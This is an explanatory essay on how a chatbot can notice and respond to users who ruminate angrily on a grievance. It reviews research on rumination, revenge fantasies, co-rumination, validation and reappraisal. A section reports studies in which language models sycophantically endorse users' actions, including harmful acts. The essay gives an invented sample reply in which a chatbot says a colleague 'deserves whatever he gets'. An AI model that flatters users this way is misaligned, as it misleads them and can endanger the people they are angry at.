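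## Noticing when going over a grievance makes it worse

Designers who let angry users talk to a chatbot have to decide how it should recognise when talking has stopped helping. Most of the relevant research is on angry rumination, and *Understanding Impulsive Aggression* (Denson, Pedersen and colleagues, 2011) counts planning revenge as part of it. People often ruminate to try to cope. They try to work out why the other person did it, or what they themselves should have said, and this can feel like progress even as their anger grows.

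### How rumination keeps anger going

Thomas Denson, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, published the multiple systems model in 2013 to explain how rumination prolongs anger and makes aggression more likely. *Neurocognitive Correlates of Rumination Risk in Children*, by Harmon, Kistner and Kofler, summarises the model's five levels.

Suppose a warehouse supervisor moves a man to the night shift in front of his colleagues. At the cognitive level, the man decides that the supervisor meant to humiliate him, and he keeps returning to the scene. At the neurobiological level, parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in thought and emotion become more active, and his body becomes more aroused. At the affective level, he feels angrier, and for longer. At the level of executive control, he has to pull his attention away from the scene to stop, and under the model's assumptions this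 effort uses up some of his self-control. At the behavioural level, he has less self-control left and is more likely to lash out.

The evidence for the steps involving anger and arousal is fairly good. In *The impact of rumination on aggressive thoughts, feelings, arousal, and behaviour*, Pedersen, Denson and colleagues (2011) compared people who dwelt on a provocation, people who dwelt on themselves and people who thought about something else. Dwelling on the provocation made aggressive acts come to mind more easily and raised systolic blood pressure. Both kinds of dwelling led to more aggressive behaviour than thinking about something else.

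A neutral prompt can be enough to start people ruminating. In Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema's experiment, the writing prompts that made students angrier were phrases such as "why people treat you the way they do", which did not mention anger and which judges had rated as emotionally neutral. A chatbot could easily ask a similar question as a polite follow-up.

### Whether rumination wears down self-control

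Denson and colleagues tested the self-control step in several ways. In one study, 54 people gave a short speech to an unseen partner, who told half of them that the speech was "juvenile and boring". The researchers then offered everyone ten Australian cents for each small cup of a vinegar drink they drank. The insulted participants drank 7.25 cups on average, and the others drank 11.17. In another study, 187 students wrote for 20 minutes about either their experience of the experiment or the layout of their campus. Among students the experimenter had insulted, those who wrote about their experience reported less self-control than those who wrote about the campus, and gave him a worse evaluation for a job he supposedly wanted.

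Later studies give less support to the idea that angry rumination weakens self-control. In *The impact of angry rumination on anger-primed cognitive control*, Lievaart, Huijding and colleagues (2017) asked 72 people to recall an infuriating event and then either ruminate or distract themselves. Rumination made people angrier, but both groups did equally well on a task that required them to press a button for some images and hold back for others. Cotter, Pothoven and colleagues found that anger rumination worsened people's mood without impairing their performance on a memory task. Harmon and colleagues tested 159 children and found no link between anger rumination and difficulty holding back a response. The general theory that self-control runs down with use is also in doubt. When 23 laboratories tried to reproduce this in 2016 with 2,141 people, they found almost no effect (d = 0.04).

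The self-control step is therefore the weakest part of the model. Someone who has brooded all evening may have as much self-control as he did that morning but want revenge more.

Denson and colleagues also found that rumination predicted aggression better than anger did. They provoked 93 students, then asked how angry they were and how much they were dwelling on the provocation. Aggression correlated at 0.67 with dwelling and at 0.45 with anger, and anger no longer predicted aggression once they accounted for dwelling. The comparison is not quite fair, because the questions about dwelling included one on how rude the experimenter was, and the measure of aggression was how badly students rated the same experimenter. Still, it suggests that a chatbot should consider how often the user returns to the same event, as well as how angry the language is.

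### Retaliating against the wrong person

Rumination can also endanger people who had nothing to do with the original offence. *Chewing on It Can Chew You Up* (Bushman, Bonacci and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments on how people who have been brooding react to a minor annoyance. In each, the researchers provoked students, got some of them to ruminate, and then had another person slightly irritate half of them. The last column of the table covers only students who were both provoked and irritated, and compares the ruminators with the rest.

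| Students | Time for rumination | Minor annoyance | Measure of aggression | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 25 minutes | An assistant read out quiz questions badly | Harsh evaluation of the assistant for a job | 0.92 |
| 385 | 20 minutes | A partner made a mildly critical comment | Hot sauce served to the partner, who hated spicy food | 0.68 |
| 93 | 8 hours | A partner made a mildly critical comment | Loudness and length of noise blasts | 0.48 |

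Ruminators were no more aggressive than other participants when nobody irritated them. In the second experiment, rumination also made no difference to students whom the researchers had not provoked earlier. Rumination seems to have made provoked students react badly to a small slight. The ruminators who reacted most negatively to their partner's comment served the most hot sauce.

Each experiment has weaknesses. The first had about seven students in each condition, and the ruminators felt worse but did not report thinking about the provocation more than the others did. In the second, the researchers excluded 38 students for serving more than 25 grams of sauce, which removed the most aggressive tenth of the sample. In the third, they told the ruminators to prepare to justify themselves to their evening partner, while the comparison group tore up the insulting evaluation and threw it away.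 Kanaya and Kawai's later experiments suggest that throwing the paper away can itself reduce anger. Still, the pattern was the same in three different set-ups, and the effect lasted a whole day.

So the person at risk may never come up in the conversation with the chatbot. The warehouse worker might spend an evening complaining about his supervisor and then scream at his daughter for spilling a drink. A program that checked only for threats against the supervisor would miss the risk to the daughter.

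Studies outside the laboratory also link rumination to aggression. Camacho, Ortega‐Ruiz and Romera (2021), in *Longitudinal associations between cybervictimization, anger rumination, and cyberaggression*, surveyed 3,017 Spanish pupils four times over 18 months. Pupils who ruminated more went on to bully others online more, but bullying others did not lead to more rumination. Surveying pupils every six months may have helped the researchers detect an effect that the Zurich study missed. *The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors* found that, in daily life, people were more likely to report aggressive thoughts and behaviour when they had been ruminating more.

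None of these studies measured serious violence. Rumination also appears to be linked mainly to hot-headed retaliation. *Angry rumination and effortful control* (2013), a survey of 359 students, linked it to reactive aggression, which is a response to provocation, rather than proactive aggression, which is a way to get something. It is less clear how much rumination contributes to planned attacks.

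### Rehearsing the act

Someone who keeps going over an insult may start to imagine what to do about it. The psychologist L. Rowell Huesmann proposed in the 1980s that people store sequences of social behaviour in memory as scripts. A script covers what is likely to happen, what to do and how it will turn out. Most people have a script for ordering in a restaurant and can follow it without thinking. Children learn aggressive scripts as they learn other scripts, by watching and doing.

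In Huesmann's theory, a person notices something about a situation, such as a sneer, and searches memory for a script that fits. He then acts on the script if he judges it acceptable and likely to work. Rehearsing a script makes it easier to retrieve, and lets him add detail and connect it to new cues. If the warehouse worker imagines shoving his supervisor every time he hears the man's voice, the voice may eventually bring the shove to mind before anything else. An accommodating chatbot could make matters worse by helping him rehearse and by telling him that the act is acceptable.

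Rehearsing aggressive scripts is common, and most people who do it are not criminals. Gilbert and Daffern (2017) reviewed the research in *Aggressive scripts, violent fantasy and violent behavior* and noted that people with no history of offending or mental illness often report it. For *Aggressive Script Rehearsal in Adult Offenders*, Hosie, Dunne and colleagues (2022) questioned 94 imprisoned Australian men. Those with a history of repeated and severe aggression rehearsed more often and imagined more serious violence than the others, and their scripts had become more severe over time. In a community sample, Fernandez found that people who ruminated on anger were more likely to rehearse aggressive scripts, and that both habits predicted a history of aggression.

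These are correlations, so they do not show that rehearsal leads to violence. Men who fight often may rehearse more because they have more fights to replay, and a hot temper or a dangerous neighbourhood could lead to both fighting and rehearsal. The prisoners also reported their own fantasies and histories of violence, so men who were more willing to admit to one may have been more willing to admit to the other.

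An experiment could settle whether rehearsing violent thoughts causes assaults by reducing rehearsal and counting later assaults, but rehearsal is difficult to reduce. Morrison (2020) evaluated therapy groups that targeted aggressive scripts and poor control of emotion. Participants improved in several areas linked to rehearsal but did not rehearse significantly less.

The best causal evidence that imagining or planning an action makes people more likely to do it comes from harmless behaviour. In a 1982 experiment, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter asked some American residents to imagine themselves using cable television and told others only about its benefits. About 47% of those who had imagined it later subscribed, against 20% of the rest. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests found that people were considerably more likely to achieve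 a goal if they had decided in advance when, where and how to act (d = 0.65). These were goals like exercising, and most people have much stronger reasons not to attack someone than not to exercise. Even so, it would be surprising if imagining a violent action in detail had no effect at all. A chatbot doesn't need to ask for such detail to be supportive.

### What revenge fantasies do for people

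There is a serious case for leaving revenge fantasies alone. People who have been injured often feel powerless, and the psychiatrist Mardi Horowitz, writing in 2007 about patients with such fantasies, acknowledged that imagining revenge can restore a sense of power and control. Almost no one who imagines revenge acts on it, so a chatbot that responded to every such fantasy with alarm would mostly alarm harmless people and might teach them to keep quiet.

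Some experiments support this view. Lindie Liang and colleagues (2018) asked 195 employees to recall mistreatment by a boss, then let some of them harm an on-screen voodoo doll representing the boss. Those who harmed the doll felt less unjustly treated afterwards. Therapists sometimes let trauma patients imagine taking revenge on an attacker, so Laura Seebauer and colleagues (2014) showed healthy volunteers a distressing film and had them practise different kinds of mental imagery. Imagining revenge did not make the volunteers feel more aggressive, though imagining a safe place comforted them at least as well.

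Mia Lillie and Peter Strelan (2016) found that fantasizing about revenge left people who generally felt powerless more dissatisfied with the justice they had received, even though a restored sense of control should matter most to them. Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert (2008) studied real revenge in a game where one player cheated the rest. Players who could punish the cheat expected to feel better for it, but they felt worse than those who had no chance to punish him, apparently because they kept thinking about him. In research on pupils at three London schools, reported by the University of Kent (2012), gang affiliates who ruminated were the most inclined to take their anger out on innocent people. The university suggested that planning revenge feels good and seems to justify the anger, which prolongs the desire for revenge.

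The favourable experiments tested a single short exercise and measured feelings immediately afterwards. They are good reason for a chatbot not to react with alarm when someone mentions a revenge fantasy. They do not cover a person who returns to the same fantasy night after night and is never satisfied by it, which is closer to what the prisoners in Hosie and colleagues' study described.

### Friends who ruminate together

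Most rumination research concerns people thinking or writing alone. The nearest parallel to ruminating with a chatbot is co-rumination between friends. Rose (2002) introduced the term in *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys* to describe friends who discuss problems at length, keep returning to them, speculate about them and focus on bad feelings. *A Closer Look at Co-Rumination* adds that the friends encourage each other to keep talking about the problem.

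Rose surveyed 608 American pupils in third to ninth grade (roughly ages 8 to 15) and found that girls co-ruminated more than boys. *Rumination in Interpersonal Relationships* (Calmes and Roberts, 2008) reports that this difference helped explain why girls were both more satisfied with their friendships and more distressed. A one-time survey cannot show whether co-rumination came before the satisfaction and distress, but a 2007 study by Rose and two colleagues followed 813 pupils for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends but also more depressed and anxious, while boys who co-ruminated more became closer to their friends without the added distress.

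So a user's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the conversations help. Girls in the follow-up study would have had good reason to rate their friends highly even as their own symptoms got worse. But this research is mostly about sadness and worry, and friends who share a grudge may behave differently.

A human friend also has limits. A 1999 study by Susan Nolen-Hoeksema and Christopher Davis found that bereaved adults who ruminated looked for more support than others but felt they received less, and reported more friction with the people around them. Friends get bored or have to go to bed, and they may know the supervisor and think he is all right. This is unpleasant for someone who wants to keep talking, but it ends the conversation. A chatbot will answer the fortieth message about the supervisor as readily as the first unless its developers have trained it to do something else.

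### What interrupts rumination

People can think about an infuriating event without getting angrier if they change the viewpoint from which they see it, which psychologists call self-distancing. In *Flies on the wall are less aggressive* (2012), Mischkowski, Kross and Bushman tested whether this works immediately after a provocation. In their first study, 94 students solved hard anagrams while loud music played and an experimenter complained over an intercom that they were not speaking up, finally snapping "Can't you follow directions?" The students then mentally replayed the scene for 45 seconds. According to Ohio State University's *"Self-Distancing" Can Help People Calm Aggressive Reactions, Study Finds* (2012), the researchers told one group to see it through their own eyes, as if it were happening again, and another to move back and watch it happen to "the distant you". A third group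 got no instructions about viewpoint.

The students who stepped back were less angry and had fewer aggressive thoughts than either of the other groups. In a second study, an unseen partner insulted the students, who could then blast that partner with noise. Those who had stepped back gave shorter and quieter blasts. The groups in this second study were small, with 26, 27 and 33 students according to Healio's *‘Self-distancing’ effective at reducing anger in the moment* (2012), and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. But the technique takes less than a minute, and the students with no instructions did worse than those who stepped back, which suggests that angry people do not usually do it unprompted.

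A chatbot could ask the warehouse worker to describe the meeting as someone at the back of the room would have seen it. It should ask this only about the meeting, because asking him to picture his revenge that way would have him rehearse it again.

Distraction is simpler, and it lowered anger in Lievaart and colleagues' experiment. The distracted students in Bushman and colleagues' first two experiments also coped better with a minor annoyance. Mischkowski argues that anger returns when the distraction ends. That may be true, but getting through the next two hours can still help a person who is about to confront somebody.

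Problem-solving addresses the cause of the anger, if the person can change it. Camacho and colleagues cite research linking problem-solving to better social behaviour than a focus on feelings, but note that rumination makes problem-solving harder. It may help to ask a different kind of question. *Effects of abstract versus concrete rumination about anger on affect* distinguishes abstract thinking, which analyses and judges, from concrete thinking about a specific situation. "Why does he always do this to me?" is abstract, while "Who decides the rota, and when can I see her?" is concrete. The theory comes from research on depression, and few studies have tested it on anger. It also needs to be applied carefully here, because concrete detail is a good sign when it is about a meeting with the manager but a bad one when it is about an assault.

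Reappraising a grievance, or reinterpreting what happened, also helps. In *All in the Mind's Eye?*, people who ruminated on an infuriating event stayed angrier and kept thinking about it more than people who reinterpreted theirs. Both groups had recalled such an event, so the difference came from how they thought about it.

### Warning signs in a conversation

Questionnaires that measure rumination show what it can sound like. One item in *A Prospective Study of Rumination and Irritability in Youth* reads "I keep wondering why this happened to me", and others cover thoughts of revenge. Wondering why something happened can be part of the problem if the person never finds an answer.

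The table shows messages that the warehouse worker might send over 40 minutes. They are invented.

| Time | What he writes | What to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 9.05 | "Mark put me on nights in front of everyone. I could hit him." | Anger, a reason for it and a common figure of speech. Many people write this after a bad day. |
| 9.14 | "In front of everyone. He didn't even look at me. Who does that?" | **Repetition without new understanding.** He has described the same scene again and drawn nothing new from it. |
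| 9.22 | "It was never about staffing. He's the reason this whole year went wrong." | **A fixed culprit.** He has ruled out other explanations and blames one man for unrelated troubles. |
| 9.31 | "I keep thinking about Friday, when it'll just be me and him." | **Growing specificity.** A general wish now has a day and a situation. |
| 9.38 | "I've been through it so many times. I walk up, he starts talking, and then he stops smiling." | **Rehearsal of the act.** He imagines a sequence, with himself carrying it out, and has done so repeatedly. |
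| 9.45 | "Feeling a lot better now, thanks." | His mood has improved, but he has not taken back anything he wrote about Friday. |

Suppose that the chatbot sympathised after each message and then asked what else Mark had done, how long it had been going on, or what the user pictured happening. Answering the last question would practically be a rehearsal. Any one of the signs could have an innocent explanation. People repeat themselves when they think nobody has understood them, and Mark may really be a bully. The combination and order of the signs matter more, because here each message takes the user closer to an act and none adds to his understanding of what happened.

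The best time to change course was 9.14, when the only sign was repetition. The chatbot could have acknowledged the humiliation once and asked him what a colleague across the room would have seen, or what he wanted sorted out by Monday. He might have answered that Mark had moved three other people, which would have given him something new to think about. If he had gone straight back to Mark's face, the chatbot should have stopped asking about Mark. By 9.31, changing the viewpoint would no longer have been enough, and the chatbot would have needed to ask directly whether he meant to hurt Mark.

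## Choosing a reply: agreement, comfort or another view

A chatbot that notices a user going over the same grievance can agree with him, comfort him or suggest another way to see what happened. Psychologists compared these replies from human listeners long before anyone tried them in chatbots, and the human studies are still the better guide to whether a reply helps people get over what upset them.

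### Comfort and recovery

Bernard Rimé, a psychologist at the University of Louvain in Belgium, studies what he calls the social sharing of emotion. He and his colleagues found that people share 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone, usually soon afterwards and often more than once. Most people believe that talking helps them recover. In 1998 Catrin Finkenauer and Rimé found that experiences people had kept secret still affected them as much as experiences they had shared. In later experiments by Emmanuelle Zech and Rimé, people who talked about an upsetting event rated the conversation as more helpful than people who talked about something unemotional did, but they recovered no better.

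Rimé explains this by separating comfort from recovery. Comfort relieves distress for a while and brings the speaker and listener closer. Recovery means that the event no longer upsets the speaker, and it requires a change in how the speaker thinks. In Rimé's model, a memory stays active because the event blocked a goal, contradicted a belief about the world, or still has the meaning the speaker first gave it, and a listener's sympathy does not change that meaning.

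In *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, Nils and Rimé (2012) tested the model with 89 psychology students, who each brought a friend, partner or sibling. The companion watched a short film about cruelty to livestock, Nazi concentration camps and girls forced into prostitution, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes. The researchers had told some students to be warm and sympathetic and others to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also had to offer a more hopeful view, for example that such footage had led to tougher laws and that people are capable of great good. Two days later, the companions watched the film again.

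| Outcome | Sympathetic against neutral listener | Hopeful view against none |
|---|---|---|
| Upset by the film, just after talking (1 to 10) | 7.01 against 6.23 | 6.17 against 7.10 |
| Upset by the film, two days later (1 to 10) | No reliable difference | 5.70 against 7.08 |
| Closeness to the listener, just after talking (1 to 7) | 6.46 against 5.95 | No reliable difference |
| Loneliness, just after talking (20 to 100) | 30.6 against 35.1 | No reliable difference |

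Sympathy made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but slightly more upset by the film. These effects were gone two days later. The hopeful view made people less upset on both days, with a difference of about d = 0.6 at the second viewing. Neither approach weakened the other's effects, so a listener who offered both could expect the benefits of both.

People with sympathetic listeners also tended to rate the conversation as more helpful (4.51 against 3.96 out of 7), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The hopeful view didn't affect these ratings, even though it was the only thing that helped people recover. As with friends who ruminate together, people's satisfaction did not reliably show how much they had benefited.

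The experiment is a limited guide to grievances. The film probably caused more horror than anger, and nobody in it had wronged the viewer. The hopeful view also came with facts that the viewer may not have known, whereas a chatbot told about a quarrel has only one person's account and no facts to add.

Stephen Lepore and colleagues had found something similar in 2004, in experiments with 115 American and 146 Spanish students, all women. The students twice watched a distressing dramatisation of a real sexual assault. After the first viewing, some didn't talk, some talked alone, some talked to a partner who validated their reactions, and some talked to a partner who challenged their reactions by offering a different, more hopeful perspective. The students with a challenging partner coped best, emotionally and physically. According to Nils and Rimé, only this group recovered better than the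 students who had not talked.

### When the emotion is anger

In *Venting Anger* (2010), Jennifer Parlamis, who studies conflict at the University of San Francisco, describes two experiments. In the first, people who vented to a therapist, a mediator or a friend ended up angrier than people who did not vent. In the second, people received either a reinforcing reply, which explained the offence by causes within the offender's control, such as selfishness, or a reinterpreting reply, which explained it by outside causes, such as pressure from above. *Venting as emotion regulation* (Parlamis, 2012) seems to report the second experiment more fully. It adds that participants recalled something that had made them angry, and that the reply came from either the offender or a third party.

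Reinforcing replies increased anger and reinterpreting replies reduced it when they came from the offender, but neither made a significant difference when it came from a third party. A chatbot is always a third party, so this finding casts doubt on whether its replies would have either effect. A colleague who says he panicked knows why he behaved as he did, and his explanation is also partly an apology, whereas a chatbot that suggests the same thing is guessing. In related work, Parlamis, Allred and Block (2010), in *Letting off steam or just steaming?*, concluded that venting does not reduce anger, and that whom people vent to and the offender's status both matter.

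A study by Michael Baer and colleagues is more encouraging. ASU News' *Venting about an unfair boss could be trouble all around, study finds* reports that they surveyed 170 London bus drivers and found that talking about an unfair supervisor was linked to more anger, less hope and less forgiveness. They then asked 105 students to bring a friend to a laboratory, where an experimenter rudely interrupted each student's task and marked correct answers as wrong. The friend then either said little or offered another view, such as "Maybe she was having a bad day." Afterwards, the experimenters asked the students to help tidy the room. Students who had not forgiven the experimenters helped very little, but a friend who offered another view reduced the damage.

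Those friends were third parties too, so Baer's results conflict with Parlamis's. Baer's experiment probably deserves more weight, because the provocation was real and recent and the researchers recorded what people did as well as what they felt. But refusing to tidy a room is much less serious than hurting someone. Hearing another view also only cancelled out the harm of talking, so the experiment did not show that angry people are better off talking than leaving the subject alone.

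In Terry College of Business' *Why venting at work just makes you angrier*, Baer's co-author Jessica Rodell says that even simply listening can strengthen a negative view of an event and prolong rumination. The same seems to apply to typed conversations. In *When chatting about negative experiences helps-and when it hurts* (2020), people whose online chat partner prompted them to take a broader perspective felt less bad and had a stronger sense of closure than people whose partner prompted them to recount the details.

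### How therapists validate without agreeing

Therapists have to offer people sympathy and also another view, which they may not want. Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people at high risk of suicide, described six levels of validation. The examples here are invented and involve a man who wants to hit a colleague.

| Level | What the therapist does | Example |
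|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays close attention | "What happened in the meeting?" |
| 2 | Reflects back what the client has said | "You felt that he made a fool of you." |
| 3 | Puts into words what the client has not said | "I wonder if you were ashamed as well as angry." |
| 4 | Explains the reaction by the client's past | "Your last boss bullied you, so you'd be quick to expect it." |
| 5 | Recognises what is reasonable in the present situation | "Most people would be angry if someone mocked them." |
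| 6 | Speaks frankly, as one person to another | "I think you'd regret hitting him, and I'd worry about you both." |

Linehan's rule is to validate only what is valid. The man's anger may fit the facts even if his wish to hit someone does not. The fourth and fifth levels are the easiest to confuse. A therapist can use the fourth for almost any reaction, because a therapist can explain why someone reacts badly without approving of the reaction. Using the fifth does mean approving, so the therapist has to be careful about what to apply it to. "Anyone would be angry" is validation, while "anyone would want to hurt him" is close to endorsement. A chatbot that had learned to be warm but not to make this distinction could slip from the first sentence to the second.

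Cognitive therapy helps an angry person consider another view of what happened. It is based on the idea that anger depends on how a person interprets an event, especially on the belief that someone did harm deliberately and without justification. The therapist asks how the client knows this, what else could explain the event, and what would happen if he acted on his anger, rather than telling him the belief is false. In 1998, Richard Beck and Ephrem Fernandez pooled 50 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy for anger, with 1,640 participants, and found an average effect size of 0.70. By that estimate, the typical treated client did better than about three quarters of untreated people. But the treatments usually lasted several sessions and often included relaxation and practice in handling provocation, so we should not expect one well-chosen question from a chatbot to do as much.

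Motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people with addictions, is meant for clients who are unsure whether they want to change. If a therapist argues for change, the client tends to argue against it and may talk himself further into his position. The therapist therefore asks questions that lead the client to give his own reasons for changing. A man who wants to hurt his colleague usually also wants to keep his job and see his children. Asking him "What has stopped you so far?" gives him a chance to say so.

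Some evidence suggests that confrontation can backfire. In 1993 Miller and two colleagues studied 42 problem drinkers and found that the more a therapist confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. Therapists may have confronted the most stubborn clients hardest, so the confrontation may not have caused the drinking. Rimé's work suggests that timing is also a problem. People who have just had an upsetting experience mostly want comfort and tend to stick to their first interpretation, so a listener who starts with a correction offers it when the speaker is least ready to hear it.

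The order of the reply therefore matters. Psychology Today's *How to Curb Complaining* (2022) recommends being a "challenger listener", who hears people out before complicating their thinking. ASU News notes that the helpful replies in Baer's research expressed concern and suggested ways to cope, rather than telling people to "get over it".

### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*), Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers, who did so in 39% of cases. The paper's chart suggests that the 48% is a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at nearly 90%.

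The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided the writer was at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature.

For the advice requests and harmful acts, Cheng and colleagues based these percentages only on replies that took a clear side, a median of 885 of the 3,027 advice replies and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts. A model that usually avoided judgement could therefore still have a high endorsement rate. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, and models released since then may behave differently. The results do show that a chatbot can side with a user against the judgement of almost everyone else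 who hears the story.

Three experiments then tested how such agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much approval changed these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

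| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller but still substantial for real conflicts, where people had their own memories to rely on. Approval left people about 25% more certain that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

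The side a reply took affected these judgements, but a warm tone made no difference, nor did the label saying whether the reply came from a person or an AI. Designers can apparently make a chatbot friendly without making users more self-righteous. Cheng and colleagues also found that approving replies mentioned the other person and his point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

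People nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. Developers who train models on users' ratings therefore have a reason to reward agreement.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral chatbot. In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Approval may have made people surer of themselves, or disapproval may have made them less sure, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

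Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In a study of 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, those who talked to an agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This is an important qualification to the *Science* paper. It could mean that a single agreeable conversation does little harm, or that neutrality does much the same harm as agreement, since Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often read neutral replies as approval.

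Ibrahim and colleagues found clearer effects on how people felt about other people. In one experiment, 592 participants discussed a personal problem with one of the chatbots and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). Another experiment divided 1,364 people among an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one and no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks. Those with the agreeing chatbot reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, and by the end were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with other people.

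These effects are small, but they could matter to someone with violent thoughts. He is less likely to confide in a friend or partner if he thinks he has already talked enough, and that person may be the only one in a position to notice that he has changed. Users may also choose the chatbot that makes this more likely. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeing one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

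None of these experiments measured violence or selected people who wanted to hurt anyone. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants. The closest measure of how someone would treat the other person was willingness to apologise, but people who refuse to apologise are usually not dangerous.

### Four replies to the same message

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot: "Ben made a fool of me in front of the whole team today. He deserves to get hurt." The chatbot could agree with him, comfort him or offer another view.

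| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Agrees | "What a nasty thing to do. He planned that, and he deserves whatever he gets." |
| Only comforts | "I'm so sorry. That sounds awful. I'm here for as long as you want to talk." |
| Lectures | "Violence is never acceptable. You should not think about a colleague in this way." |
| Acknowledges the anger, rejects the harm and offers another reading | "That sounds humiliating, and I can see why you're furious. Hurting Ben would still be wrong. You know him and I don't, but could he have been covering up a mistake of his own?" |

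The man would probably like the agreeing reply best, feel understood and want to come back. This is the safest prediction, because both research teams found it in several experiments. He would probably also be surer that he was right than if the chatbot had disapproved. It is much less certain that he would be surer than after a neutral reply, or that he would get angrier. Parlamis found no significant change in anger when a third party reinforced the complaint.

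However, these experiments tested much milder agreement than telling an angry man that a named colleague deserves to be hurt. Researchers may never learn the effect of that reply, since testing it would be unethical. A designer can still rule it out, because it offers the man little that sympathy could not, and if it does make violence more likely, Ben could be hurt.

Comfort alone would probably leave the man less lonely for an evening and just as angry when he next saw Ben. He would still believe that Ben had meant to humiliate him, because nothing in the reply would have led him to question it. The evidence for this is fairly good, although the experiments that followed people the longest used films instead of insults. The reply also doesn't mention hurting Ben. If people tend to hear approval in a neutral answer, the man could take the omission as consent.

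The evidence on the lecture is mixed. Research on motivational interviewing suggests that he would defend himself, and a man who has just lost face at work may well end the chat. Yet in the *Science* experiments, people who met with disapproval became more willing to make amends than those who met with approval. Those participants were paid to stay for the whole conversation, and in the live chat the chatbot discussed their own conflict with them for eight rounds. The lecture does not discuss what happened, so it gives the man nothing to reconsider. It will probably annoy him without changing his mind, but this is the least certain of the four predictions.

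The last reply has the best support. Nils and Rimé's results suggest that sympathy and another view work well together, and Baer's suggest that another view can limit the damage of complaining about a real insult. Li and Shih's trial with angry employees also supports this reply, since anger fell further when the chatbot validated people's feelings as well as helping them reinterpret the incident. The man would probably be somewhat less angry over the next few days than he would be after comfort alone, but Parlamis's third-party result is a reason not to expect much more. We don't know whether he would be less likely to hurt Ben, and no experiment has isolated the effect of telling someone plainly that the harm would be wrong.

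The suggestion about Ben's motives is the riskiest part of that reply. Ben may have planned it, and a chatbot that keeps making excuses for a bully will sound as if it has taken the bully's side. It should offer the kinder reading once, as a question, and drop it if the man has good reason to disagree. It could then ask what he wants to happen next at work, a useful question whether or not Ben is innocent. Users often press chatbots for more agreement, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, and this man may insist that Ben did it on purpose. The chatbot can accept that he may be right and still say that hurting Ben would be wrong.

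## Telling a passing thought from a plan

Once a user ties his anger to a particular day and situation, as the warehouse worker did with Friday, a chatbot needs to find out whether he means it. The obvious way is to ask, but many people hesitate because they fear the question will put the idea in someone's head or make a vague idea definite.

### The fear of planting the idea

Some people fear that asking about violent thoughts will encourage them. Researchers have tested this mainly with suicidal thoughts. In a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors, 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in depressed elderly patients because the questions might encourage suicide. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) cites this survey and reviews 13 papers published between 2001 and 2013. None of the papers found a statistically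 significant rise in suicidal thoughts after people answered questions about them.

The most informative of these studies is a 2005 trial by Madelyn Gould and colleagues. They gave 1,172 high-school students a questionnaire that included questions about suicide, gave another 1,170 a version without those questions, and surveyed everyone again two days later. Students who had answered the suicide questions were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than students who had not. Among depressed students, those who had answered them were less distressed.

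Dazzi and colleagues also suggest that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but the evidence for that is weaker. Several of the papers tested telephone counselling or follow-up calls after a suicide attempt, so the benefit could have come from the help rather than from being asked about suicide.

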